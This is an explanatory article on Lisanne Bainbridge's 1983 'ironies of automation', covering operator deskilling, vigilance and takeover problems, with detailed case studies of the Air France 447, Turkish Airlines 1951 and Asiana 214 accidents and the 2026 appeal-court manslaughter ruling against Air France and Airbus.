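# Ironies of automation and the loss of the human ability to take back control

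## The 1983 argument that automation weakens the people meant to take over

The ironies of automation are the ways in which automating a task makes the human part of it harder instead of removing it. The phrase comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper in the control-engineering journal *Automatica*. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied process-plant operators, who keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits from a control room. She argued that a person who only watches a machine do a job gradually loses the ability to do it, yet is usually expected to take over when the machine fails. Researchers have since applied the argument to airliners, ships, power grids and cars, and more recently to artificial intelligence.

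In 1979, a reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shook confidence in nuclear power, which most people had thought safe. Investigators found operator error among the accident's causes. According to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for systems without human operators. Bainbridge, in her 1983 paper, was one of several researchers who explained why removing operators would make matters worse.

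### The tasks left over

Bainbridge wrote that engineers who automate a plant may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so as someone to remove from the system. She found two ironies in this attitude. First, designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she conceded that the people who had collected data on this were reluctant to publish it because the figures are hard to interpret. Second, designers who try to remove the operator still leave that person every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and possibly nobody has given much thought to the displays or training that would support them.

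In practice, the operator is left to watch the automatic system and to step in or call someone more experienced when it does not work correctly. In a takeover, a person resumes a task that a machine had been doing, either by choice or because the machine stopped. In a handback, the machine returns the task to the person, often suddenly and because something has failed.

To take over, a person must notice that something is wrong, diagnose the problem and carry out the right action. Bainbridge makes a similar division. She separately discusses monitoring, the cognitive skill of finding the fault and the manual skill of controlling the process, because each weakens for its own reasons, and she begins with manual skill.

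### Hands, knowledge and the picture in the head

Suppose an operator needs to raise the temperature of a vessel by ten degrees, and the heat takes a few minutes to come through after the steam valve opens. A practised operator opens the valve by about the right amount, waits, and adjusts it once. A novice sees nothing happen, opens the valve further, overshoots, then closes it too far and undershoots. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators brought the output smoothly to its new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Practised operators have learned gain (how large a correction to make for a given error) and timing, the refinements that Bainbridge says deteriorate with disuse.

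A former expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may have become a beginner again, and may drive the process into oscillation on taking over. Operators who cannot judge how large an adjustment to make have to act, wait for the result and correct. If the result looks odd, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their own input. Correcting their own errors adds to their workload. Something has probably already gone wrong when a person has to take over, so Bainbridge concluded that this person needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

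Deskilling is the loss, through lack of use, of a skill a person once had, and it includes losing the ability to reason about a fault as well as the ability to steer. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. As an example, Bainbridge asks readers to consider any subject in which they once passed a school examination and which they have not thought about since. Operators also develop the knowledge needed to invent a strategy for an unfamiliar fault only by using it and getting feedback on whether the strategy worked. She did not think classroom teaching could replace this, because without practical exercises trainees would probably not understand or remember much of the theory.

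This led Bainbridge to worry that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once been manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. A newer term, never-skilling, describes the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start.

Lost skill makes delegation (giving a task or decision to an AI system, with or without human supervision) hard to reverse. An organisation can switch a system off in a moment, but it can take the work back only if it still has people who can do it. Once the skilled workers have retired, training replacements takes years of practice on real cases, and the people who could have taught them are gone.

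Even a fully skilled operator has to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge discussed this under the heading of working storage. The usual term today is situation awareness, or knowing the present state of the system, what it means and what will happen next. Operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, not just its readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. She reports that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. A sudden handback leaves no time for this. The operator must either act at once on very little information or spend time checking and thinking while the fault develops.

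### Watching a machine that seldom fails

These difficulties remain even when the operator only has to watch and call the supervisor if something looks wrong, because the supervisor is out of practice too. Bainbridge also cites laboratory research on vigilance, going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. The classic way to make operators pay attention is to have them keep a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

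A long period of good service makes the problem worse because it encourages complacency, which means checking a machine less than one should because it has worked well so far. Bainbridge did not use the word, but she described the behaviour and expected it of any operator whose equipment had run acceptably for a long time.

Even a fully alert operator cannot verify in real time that a computer is correctly following fully specified rules, because it decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Yet the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, whom it now asks to check the computer's work. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called the monitor's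 task impossible, which is a little strong, since checking a result is often easier than producing it. A pilot may never be able to hold a speed as exactly as a machine does, but can still read that the speed is thirty knots low. Her argument is strongest where a bad decision shows no such simple sign.

Automatic control can even hide the fault from the person watching, because a controller cancels deviations. If a tank springs a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level on the operator's display stays where it should be until the valve is fully open. Strauch describes a 1985 aircraft accident that followed this course. A Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot countered with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit,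 sounded an alert and disengaged. The plane fell into a steep spiral dive. The pilots regained control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the water, and landed safely. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor the instruments properly, and thought that prompt manual control after the engine failure would probably have prevented the accident.

Some operators seem to have sensed that they were losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. She suggested that part of being skilled is knowing you can take over if necessary. Without that skill, the job is very boring yet carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to develop or maintain the qualities they need to handle that responsibility.

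### Remedies, and what limits them

Bainbridge devoted much of her paper to ways of coping with the problems of automation, and she did not argue against automating. She noted a limit to nearly every remedy she proposed.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills. If managers found that laughable, they would have to provide simulator practice. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, while fast and accurate reactions need a high-fidelity one. But simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, or foreseeable faults whose effects on the system are unknown. She therefore wanted simulators to teach general strategies more than set responses. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and she found it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them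 to think when the procedures don't apply.

An oil spill that Strauch recounts shows that operators can notice a problem quickly and still misdiagnose it. In 2010 a pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, almost immediately. The controllers diagnosed a column separation, a break in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. Their procedure for that was to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps for nearly an hour and a half in total, driving oil out through the rupture. The supervisors they consulted agreed with the diagnosis. They did not learn of the rupture for more than 17 hours, until someone at the site told them. The spill came to over 800,000 gallons. The controllers had practised on simulators, but the training had become routine and had not prepared them for this.

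Alarms help operators notice faults, and Bainbridge accepted that a plant might even need alarms on its alarms. But she warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse people. The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced this difficulty in 2009, when several warnings sounded together. To expose hidden faults, she wanted automatic systems to check for unusual changes in the variables they were correcting, and to fail obviously. She thought gradual failure in a monitored machine was harder to see, although engineers often count gradual degradation as a strength in human performance.

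Bainbridge's advice on shutdown depends on how much time a failure leaves. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, the plant should stop automatically. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. If the process can safely be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If the failure unfolds within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, even an operator with full situation awareness would respond too late, so a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. Bainbridge wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures that unfold at speeds between these extremes, operators can gain time with manual responses practised until they are automatic. This requires frequent practice on a good simulator, and enough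 understanding of the system to be sure that the drills cover every category of failure.

She also argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even where a faster and less intelligible method would work better. Operators of a smoothly running plant also miss the practice that operators elsewhere get from dealing with frequent alarms. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony. A manager looking at years of trouble-free running will see little reason to pay for that training.

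Some of the evidence Bainbridge reviewed suggests that automation can help operators. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots flying on autopilot reported planning less deeply when outside conditions were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore help a person in trouble, provided that it keeps working and the person knows which tasks it is handling.

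### What became of the argument

Strauch found that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by November 2016, more than three times as many as had cited an earlier article by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry that raised similar concerns about cockpits. Strauch, who spent part of his career at the US accident investigation agency and worked on both the 747SP and the Marshall cases, judged the ironies still unresolved and added others. One is that automation can hide an operator's existing weaknesses. The captain of a turboprop that crashed at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight examinations before passing each on a second attempt, and he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. Another is that designers keep adding functions faster than companies train people to use them.

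Accidents are a skewed sample of takeovers. Successful takeovers seldom lead to investigation reports, so a list of failures cannot show how often takeovers fail. Strauch also reports that accidents have become rarer. The United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year in the early 1980s, but when he wrote, it had not had a fatal airline crash for four years. He credits better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training, along with automatic warnings of terrain and other aircraft.

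An example with invented numbers shows how the record and the argument can both be right. Suppose an automatic system fails once in 10,000 hours and a human monitor misses one failure in ten, so one failure gets through every 100,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable and expect one in a million hours. But the monitor, who now almost never sees a failure, misses half of them, so the actual rate is one in 200,000 hours. Bainbridge described this pattern, in which safety improves by much less than the engineers calculated while the human safeguard gets worse. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, a conference paper that applies her work to the oversight of AI, warns against treating a human monitor as an independent safeguard, because the system's own behaviour partly determines how well the person monitors it.

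Later researchers called the human side of this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been watching a task instead of doing it take over more slowly or less well. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes this to a loss of situation awareness, caused by poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and the weaker mental engagement of someone who is only watching. She sums up three decades of research in what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. She expects the same of AI, with the added difficulty that people often cannot see what a learned system bases its behaviour on.

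Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the criticism to their own discipline, the study of how people and equipment work together. They argue that it has treated the worker as a fallible machine part since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the abilities of people and machines. They also say that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the substitution principle, the assumption that a new device has only its intended effects, so that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing anything else. Her paper can be read as a catalogue of the other changes that automation causes.

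Bainbridge emphasized what operators lose, while Hollnagel and Dekker emphasize the risk that training and procedures will suppress the improvisation that keeps badly designed systems running. They cite anaesthetic teams who worked through an elaborate set-up of a new monitoring system before every heart bypass operation so that it would show blood pressure in a usable form. Their essay is conceptual and does not measure how well people take back control. It does point out that much of a system's apparent reliability may come from people working around its flaws, which accident reports tend to miss.

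### Flying by hand and by machine

Much of the accident evidence comes from airliners, so some aviation terms need defining. According to *Criteria for Operational Approval of Auto Flight Guidance Systems* (1997), from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an autopilot controls an aircraft's pitch (the nose-up or nose-down angle), its roll (the banking of the wings) and in some cases its yaw (the swing of the nose to left or right). An autothrottle sets engine thrust to hold a speed or a vertical path. A flight director only shows command cues on the main display, which pilots follow by hand or use to check the autopilot. Manual flying means controlling the aircraft by hand with the autopilot off, with or without those cues. On average, pilots do this for only a small part of a flight, usually takeoff and landing, according to the FAA's *Flightpath Management*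 (2022). Pilots can combine the systems in many ways, which makes room for mode confusion, the mistaken belief that an automatic system is in one setting when it is in another.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing, grows so large that the smooth airflow over the wing breaks up and it loses lift. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* points out that a stall depends on this angle and not directly on speed, but a slowing aircraft needs a larger angle to stay level, so losing speed can lead to a stall. Many airliners have a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) lists mode confusion and an unexpected switch from automatic to manual flight among the possible causes. The most important step in recovery is to reduce the angle of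 attack. This usually means lowering the nose and losing height, probably several thousand feet at high altitude, even when the pilot can see that the aircraft is already falling.

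## How the crew of Air France 447 lost control after the autopilot disconnected

On 1 June 2009 Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled at about 38,000 feet over the Atlantic and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The engines were working, and the fault that set off the accident, a loss of reliable airspeed readings, had cleared within about a minute. The record only partly supports the common claim that the accident proves automation weakens pilots' flying skills, because the two co-pilots had never practised much of what they needed to do.

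Searchers recovered the flight recorders in May 2011 from the seabed, 3,900 metres down. The main account of the recorders' contents is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority. The BEA works to improve safety and does not assign blame.

### From disconnection to impact

The flight was too long for two pilots under the airline's duty limits, so it carried a captain and two co-pilots. At about 02:02 (all times are UTC) the captain left the cockpit to rest. The younger co-pilot, who was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, stayed in the right-hand seat as the pilot flying and served as the captain's relief. The other co-pilot, who was 37 and had 6,547 hours, monitored from the left-hand seat. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet, in cloud and slight turbulence.

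An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that take in the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the higher the pressure in the tube. The A330 has three, all heated to keep ice out. But some clouds at high altitude hold so many ice crystals that they pile up in the tube faster than the heater can melt them. The pressure in the tube then drops, and so does the indicated speed, although the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears in a minute or two.

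Ice crystals probably blocked the probes at 02:10:05. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust (Airbus's autothrottle). The co-pilot on the right said he had the controls. A gust had started the aircraft rolling to the right, and he moved his sidestick left and back, which raised the nose. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds.

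The pilot flying moved the stick almost from stop to stop to control the roll, and within ten seconds he had pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees. The aircraft was soon climbing at roughly 6,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The monitoring pilot saw the climb and asked him several times to go down. The pilot flying pushed the nose down several times, and the climb slowed. By 02:10:49 the nose was a little above six degrees, the roll was under control and the angle of attack was just under five degrees. The aircraft was slow and more than 2,000 feet too high, but it had not stalled.

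Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers to full power and pulled the nose up. Over the next minute the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail that trims the aircraft in pitch, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees and began to sink. At 02:11:37 the pilot on the left took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

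The captain returned at about 02:11:42. Within seconds the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose still up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The pilot flying held the stick back for about half a minute, then pushed it forward for a time. Every valid angle-of-attack reading was above 35 degrees. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, still 16 degrees nose-up.

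### The controls, the cues and the warnings

On an A330 the sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which decide how far to move the control surfaces according to rules called control laws. Under normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the computers switched to a version of alternate law, which has no such limit, so pulling back could now stall the aircraft. In pitch, the stick still commanded a load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over), much as before, and the automatic trimming continued. In roll, the stick now moved the surfaces directly. The crew had noticed the change, because the monitoring pilot mentioned alternate law aloud at 02:10:16.

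In a BEA simulation of the flight without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually but its pitch and height changed little, so his inputs caused the climb. He may have first pulled back because he thought the aircraft was descending. The computers correct the measured altitude for speed, so the false drop in speed also lowered the indicated altitude, by 300 to 350 feet on two of the three systems. Nobody can be sure what he saw, because the recorder stored the speeds from the left-hand display and the standby instrument but not from his own display.

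The cockpit was also noisy. One alarm marked the autopilot's disconnection, an altitude alert sounded, and a chime repeated every five seconds while the thrust stayed locked at its last setting. The stall warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds, for less than a second each time. The BEA calculated that it should have continued until about 02:10:15 and then started again. The warning is triggered at a threshold angle of attack, which is lower at high Mach numbers (the aircraft's speed relative to that of sound) because the wing stalls at a smaller angle there. With all three probes iced, the computers used a falsely low Mach number and raised the threshold to around ten degrees, which probably cut the warning short.

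The flight director gave the crew poor guidance. Its bars disappear when the computers lose two of their three sources of air data, and return automatically when two sources agree again. They came and went several times. When they reappeared at 02:10:26, they commanded a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and from 02:10:47 to 02:11:40 they commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The main display therefore showed a command to climb for 49 of the 54 seconds that the stall warning sounded continuously. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch the flight directors off, but they never did. The recorded data cannot show whether the pilot flying was following the bars.

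The arrow on the speed scale, which predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, may also have suggested that the aircraft was going too fast. As a probe thawed, the indicated speed jumped back up, and the BEA calculated that the arrow could have shown a marked acceleration at about the time the stall warning began. Airline pilots learn to treat overspeed as a serious danger. In December 2008 Airbus had told operators that crews could confuse the shaking of a low-speed stall with shaking caused by excessive speed, but it had not added that excessive speed does not cause such shaking on its fly-by-wire aircraft.

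At about 02:11:45 the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall and falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so to prevent false alarms the system ignores them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, as they were now. Some thirty seconds later the pilot flying correctly pushed forward. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. No instrument displayed the angle of attack, and a pilot going by the sound alone could have concluded that pushing forward was causing the stall. The pattern was not consistent, though, as the BEA connected two of the warning's ten returns with a nose-up input.

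### Lost skill and skill never learned

During the takeover, the crew did best at noticing what was wrong. Within seconds they saw that the displayed speeds were wrong, and the monitoring pilot soon saw that the aircraft was climbing. But neither co-pilot connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and neither they nor the captain ever diagnosed the stall. By about 02:11:06 all three airspeed displays were correct again and agreed on 185 knots, about 90 knots below cruising speed. The crew had these correct readings for more than half a minute, but they came from instruments that had just failed, and the stall then made the readings invalid again.

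The crew's response went wrong before they needed to diagnose the problem. Pilots were supposed to know by heart the drill for unreliable airspeed in the cruise, which was to switch off the automatic systems and hold the nose at five degrees with a set thrust. This keeps the aircraft safe while the crew works out which speed to believe. But it was not entirely clear when to use the drill. Air France asked Airbus about the procedure in September 2008, and Airbus answered that the memory drill applied only where safety was at risk, which it said was not the case in the cruise.

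There is some evidence that the pilots' skills had faded. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours and 16 landings, and his colleague 204 hours and 9 landings. Each had made only about one landing for every 23 hours in the air, so they had few chances to fly manually. An internal Air France commission had reported in 2006 that some long-haul pilots, and some who had trained from scratch for the airline, had weak piloting skills. It also described a noticeable loss of general aeronautical knowledge.

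The co-pilots may never have learned to handle a stall at high altitude, rather than having lost the skill. All pilots practise stalls in light aircraft during their first training. The co-pilots' airliner training had covered the approach to a stall only as a demonstration at low altitude, when they qualified on the smaller A320. Neither their A330 conversion courses nor their regular simulator sessions covered it again. The BEA's training records for them list no exercise at high altitude. The captain had done some at a previous airline, including a stall exercise at 33,000 feet, but he was out of the cockpit when the speeds failed.

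Disuse also explains little about the crew's handling of the airspeed drill. The pilot flying had practised it in an A330 simulator on 2 February 2009, four months before the crash, and the other two had done the same exercise within the previous fifteen months. The simulated failure came shortly after take-off, with the aircraft in normal law and no alarms sounding. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise and that they expected to have to use the drill. The failure on the night of the crash looked quite different from the one the crew had practised. It came at 35,000 feet, with several alarms, a changed control law and no message that named the cause.

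The margin before a stall shrinks with altitude. At Mach 0.8, the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal one. The stall drill of the time told pilots to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust together, and to expect a minimal loss of height. Engines have power to spare near the ground but very little near an A330's ceiling, which is set by engine thrust, so the crew must descend to regain speed. The pilot flying applied thrust but did not reduce the angle of attack. His reaction would have done far less harm in normal law, where he could have pulled back without stalling.

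The BEA also noted that Airbus's training manual called it superfluous to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes, because the aircraft had protections against them. This illustrates one of Bainbridge's ironies, since the automation was good enough to justify dropping the training but withdrew its protection just when the pilots needed that training. Better use of the simulators would have helped only up to a point, because their data covered only the range in which Airbus had flight-tested the aircraft. They could reproduce the approach to a stall but not a full stall.

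Much of this happened because the pilots had never learned the skills they needed, but I don't think that explains all of it, since keeping the nose close to where it already was doesn't take unusual skill.

Raising the nose to 11 degrees and moving the stick from stop to stop was coarse handling at any altitude. One accident cannot show whether more practice at flying by hand would have prevented it. Finding out requires tests on many pilots, like those researchers later ran in a 747 simulator with unreliable airspeed.

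### The crews who kept control

The BEA also studied thirteen earlier cases in which crews successfully took over after A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in the cruise, four of them at Air France. Each time, the autopilot disconnected by itself and the control law changed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. In one case, the indicated speed was invalid continuously for three minutes and twenty seconds, whereas Flight 447's left-hand display was initially wrong for 29 seconds.

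All thirteen aircraft stayed within safe limits. Their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, except when five crews deliberately descended by up to 3,500 feet after a stall warning. Yet the BEA found no sign that any crew had carried out the memory drill or the longer procedure, and four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. In a wider comparison of seventeen events, crews reported that the situation was hard to analyse, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with everything else they saw.

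These crews succeeded with little diagnosis, by holding a cruise attitude or descending slightly while the probes cleared. Their success is evidence against the idea that a general decline in manual skill is enough to explain Flight 447, because they flew the same kind of aircraft with the same automation. It is much weaker evidence of whether they could have recovered from a stall, which none of them had to do. The BEA could study only events for which it had enough data, so thirteen successes in thirteen events can't be taken as the success rate for all such events.

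A crew of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to disaster in November 2003. The BEA left this case out of the thirteen because it had no crew report. After at least two probes iced up at 36,000 feet, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, much as the Air France pilot later did, and one pulled as far as the stick would go. The nose eventually rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack to 10 degrees. But each time the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward hard, which was the opposite of the Air France pilot's response. The ride was violent enough to leave people briefly weightless, but the aircraft's height changed by less than 600 feet over four minutes.

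Airbus and Air France both knew that the failures were becoming more common. Airbus had learned of sixteen such incidents during cruise between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. Air France crews had filed nine reports since May 2008, and after the crash the airline found six more events in its recorded flight data. In November 2008 it sent its A330 and A340 pilots a note about the incidents that did not repeat the airspeed procedure. It later decided to replace the probes on the whole fleet. The first new ones arrived on 26 May 2009, six days before the accident, but the aircraft flying as Flight 447 still had the old type.

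Airbus had classed the failure as "major", a grade too low to call for stronger action, because it assumed that crews were trained in the procedure. European regulators also assumed that pilots had basic handling skills and suitable training when they judged how serious a failure was, and in March 2009 they decided not to make new probes mandatory. The safety case thus relied on the pilots as its last safeguard, but the airline's exercise prepared them for the failure only at low altitude.

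### The manslaughter case

French courts spent years considering whether that reliance was a crime. According to a chronology from the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, and appeal judges sent it to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France on 17 April 2023. It found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges. They still appealed the acquittal, to allow the appeals procedure to run its full course, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

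On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court's list of the companies' faults, names four by Airbus. The company had not provided a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure in its first seconds. It had not introduced a proper stall-recovery procedure before the accident, although experts thought the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet. It had kept the failure's severity rating too low, at "major", which the court said had prevented regulators from ordering corrective action and the aircraft from being grounded. It had also been slow to tell airlines about a known risk.

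The court found Air France at fault for training that was missing or unsuited to what the crew faced, and for not making enough use of its own pilots' reports from 2008 and 2009. It ruled that each of the six faults contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the defence that the pilots' errors had broken the causal chain. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted, and that "nothing can be held against them", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

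The ruling fits the BEA's evidence on training well. The court's reported conclusion that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible" is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because the BEA listed inappropriate control inputs among the events that led to the crash, and thirteen other crews had kept control after the same kind of failure. A court can reasonably decline to blame pilots for lacking skills that nobody taught them, but their control inputs still help explain the crash.

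Both companies had blamed pilot error. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the ruling, objected that the decision contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions. Air France said that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", Claims Journal reports. Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which examines whether the judges applied the law correctly but does not revisit the facts, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* (2026). It can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial. Lawyers had warned that further appeals could take years, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), and a lawyer for the families said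 that a second full retrial was possible.

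## Three airliners whose crews did not notice their falling speed

The crew of Air France 447 noticed within seconds that something was wrong, but never worked out what. On three other flights, the pilots let the speed fall too far on the approach to landing and noticed only when almost no time was left. Colgan Air 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009; Turkish Airlines 1951 crashed near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009; and Asiana 214 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. In each case, a pilot could have prevented the accident by adding thrust a little sooner, which takes no special skill.

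A dangerous loss of speed is hard to spot on an approach because the pilots intend to slow down. The speed drops as planned until it reaches the value they have chosen for landing. If it keeps dropping steadily after that, the aircraft is in danger, but the display looks much as it did a moment earlier.

### A faulty altimeter at Amsterdam

The Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 had three pilots in the cockpit. The captain, who had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, was instructing a first officer from the Turkish Air Force on his seventeenth training flight with passengers. A safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

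A 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure its height above the ground. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to the left one, which gave a height of minus eight feet and did not register this as an error. The autothrottle used that altimeter. As the aircraft left 2,000 feet with its flaps out, the false reading put the autothrottle into "retard flare", a mode that closes the throttles for touchdown and normally starts below 27 feet. The autopilot used the working right altimeter and kept following the glide path, a radio signal that slopes down to the runway. To stay on it as the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose.

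At first the idle thrust looked normal. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft in so close to the runway that it met the glide path from above, and the crew wanted the engines at idle because they had to lose height and speed together. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch board, Dekker (2009) calculated that the automation behaved as the crew expected for 70 seconds. After that, the pilots had to notice that the speed had not stopped falling and the thrust had not come back. Dekker argued from earlier research that people are bad at noticing when something fails to happen, particularly when a system has started out by doing what they wanted.

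The pilots knew about the altimeter fault. False landing-gear warnings had sounded during the descent, the captain had said "radio altimeter", and the safety pilot mentioned the failure again little more than a minute before the stall warning. But they were using the right-hand autopilot, and Boeing's manuals gave them reason to think that this kept the left altimeter's errors from affecting the controls. Neither the manuals nor the training mentioned that the autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying. The word "RETARD" on the cockpit display would not have revealed the problem either, because it appeared both in the flare mode and in an ordinary descent mode that leads back to speed control.

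At about 750 feet the speed dropped below the 144 knots the crew had selected. It kept dropping for 24 seconds, until the stick shaker started at 460 feet with the speed close to 107 knots. Meanwhile, the pilots were going through the landing checklist, which the steep approach had delayed, and the safety pilot was telling the cabin crew to prepare for landing. The captain called out "500 feet" from a display that showed a speed about 19 knots too low at the same eye level. A box around the speed flashed amber for the last nine seconds before the stick shaker started, and nobody mentioned it.

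The first officer responded to the stick shaker within a second. He pushed the control column forward and moved the thrust levers about halfway. The captain then announced that he had control, and the first officer probably let go. The autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots switched it off, but the levers stayed at idle for another seven seconds. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and a stalled 737 needs 500 to 800 feet to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured. Simulator tests showed that full thrust at the first warning would have saved the aircraft.

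The two pilots' reactions are some of the better evidence of deskilling in these three accidents. The first officer had qualified on the 737 two months earlier and had practised this recovery during the course. The captain had apparently last practised it about thirteen years before, since European rules did not require it in refresher training. The first officer began making the right movements, but the captain interrupted him. This is only one pair of pilots, though, and airlines expect a captain to take over from a trainee in an emergency.

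The Dutch board blamed both the altimeter fault and the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch and to recover properly. It also held that the captain should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because the aircraft was not yet ready to land. It found no sign of fatigue. It wrote that the pilots' distraction "may well indicate a great reliance" on automatic systems, and added that pilots get little or no training for failures in systems that seldom fail.

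Dekker put more weight on the design. Turkish Airlines' training at least matched the industry standard, so he concluded that few other airlines could assume they were safe from the same surprise. After the crash, Boeing advised crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objected that telling pilots to watch a machine more closely goes against decades of research, and that a single fault could still cause the same loss of thrust.

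In January 2020 the New York Times reported that the Dutch board had largely left Dekker's study out of its 2010 report after comments from American parties, including Boeing and the FAA, according to NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020). *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing* recounts that the board published the study a day later. The official who had led the American team replied that investigators often change reports in this way, according to the NZ Herald. The 2010 report still uses Dekker's term "automation surprise", and it accepts that the crew could not have worked out the danger from what they had been taught.

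### An idle throttle at San Francisco

No equipment failed on Asiana 214. Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's operations for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation worked exactly as designed and the crew misunderstood it.

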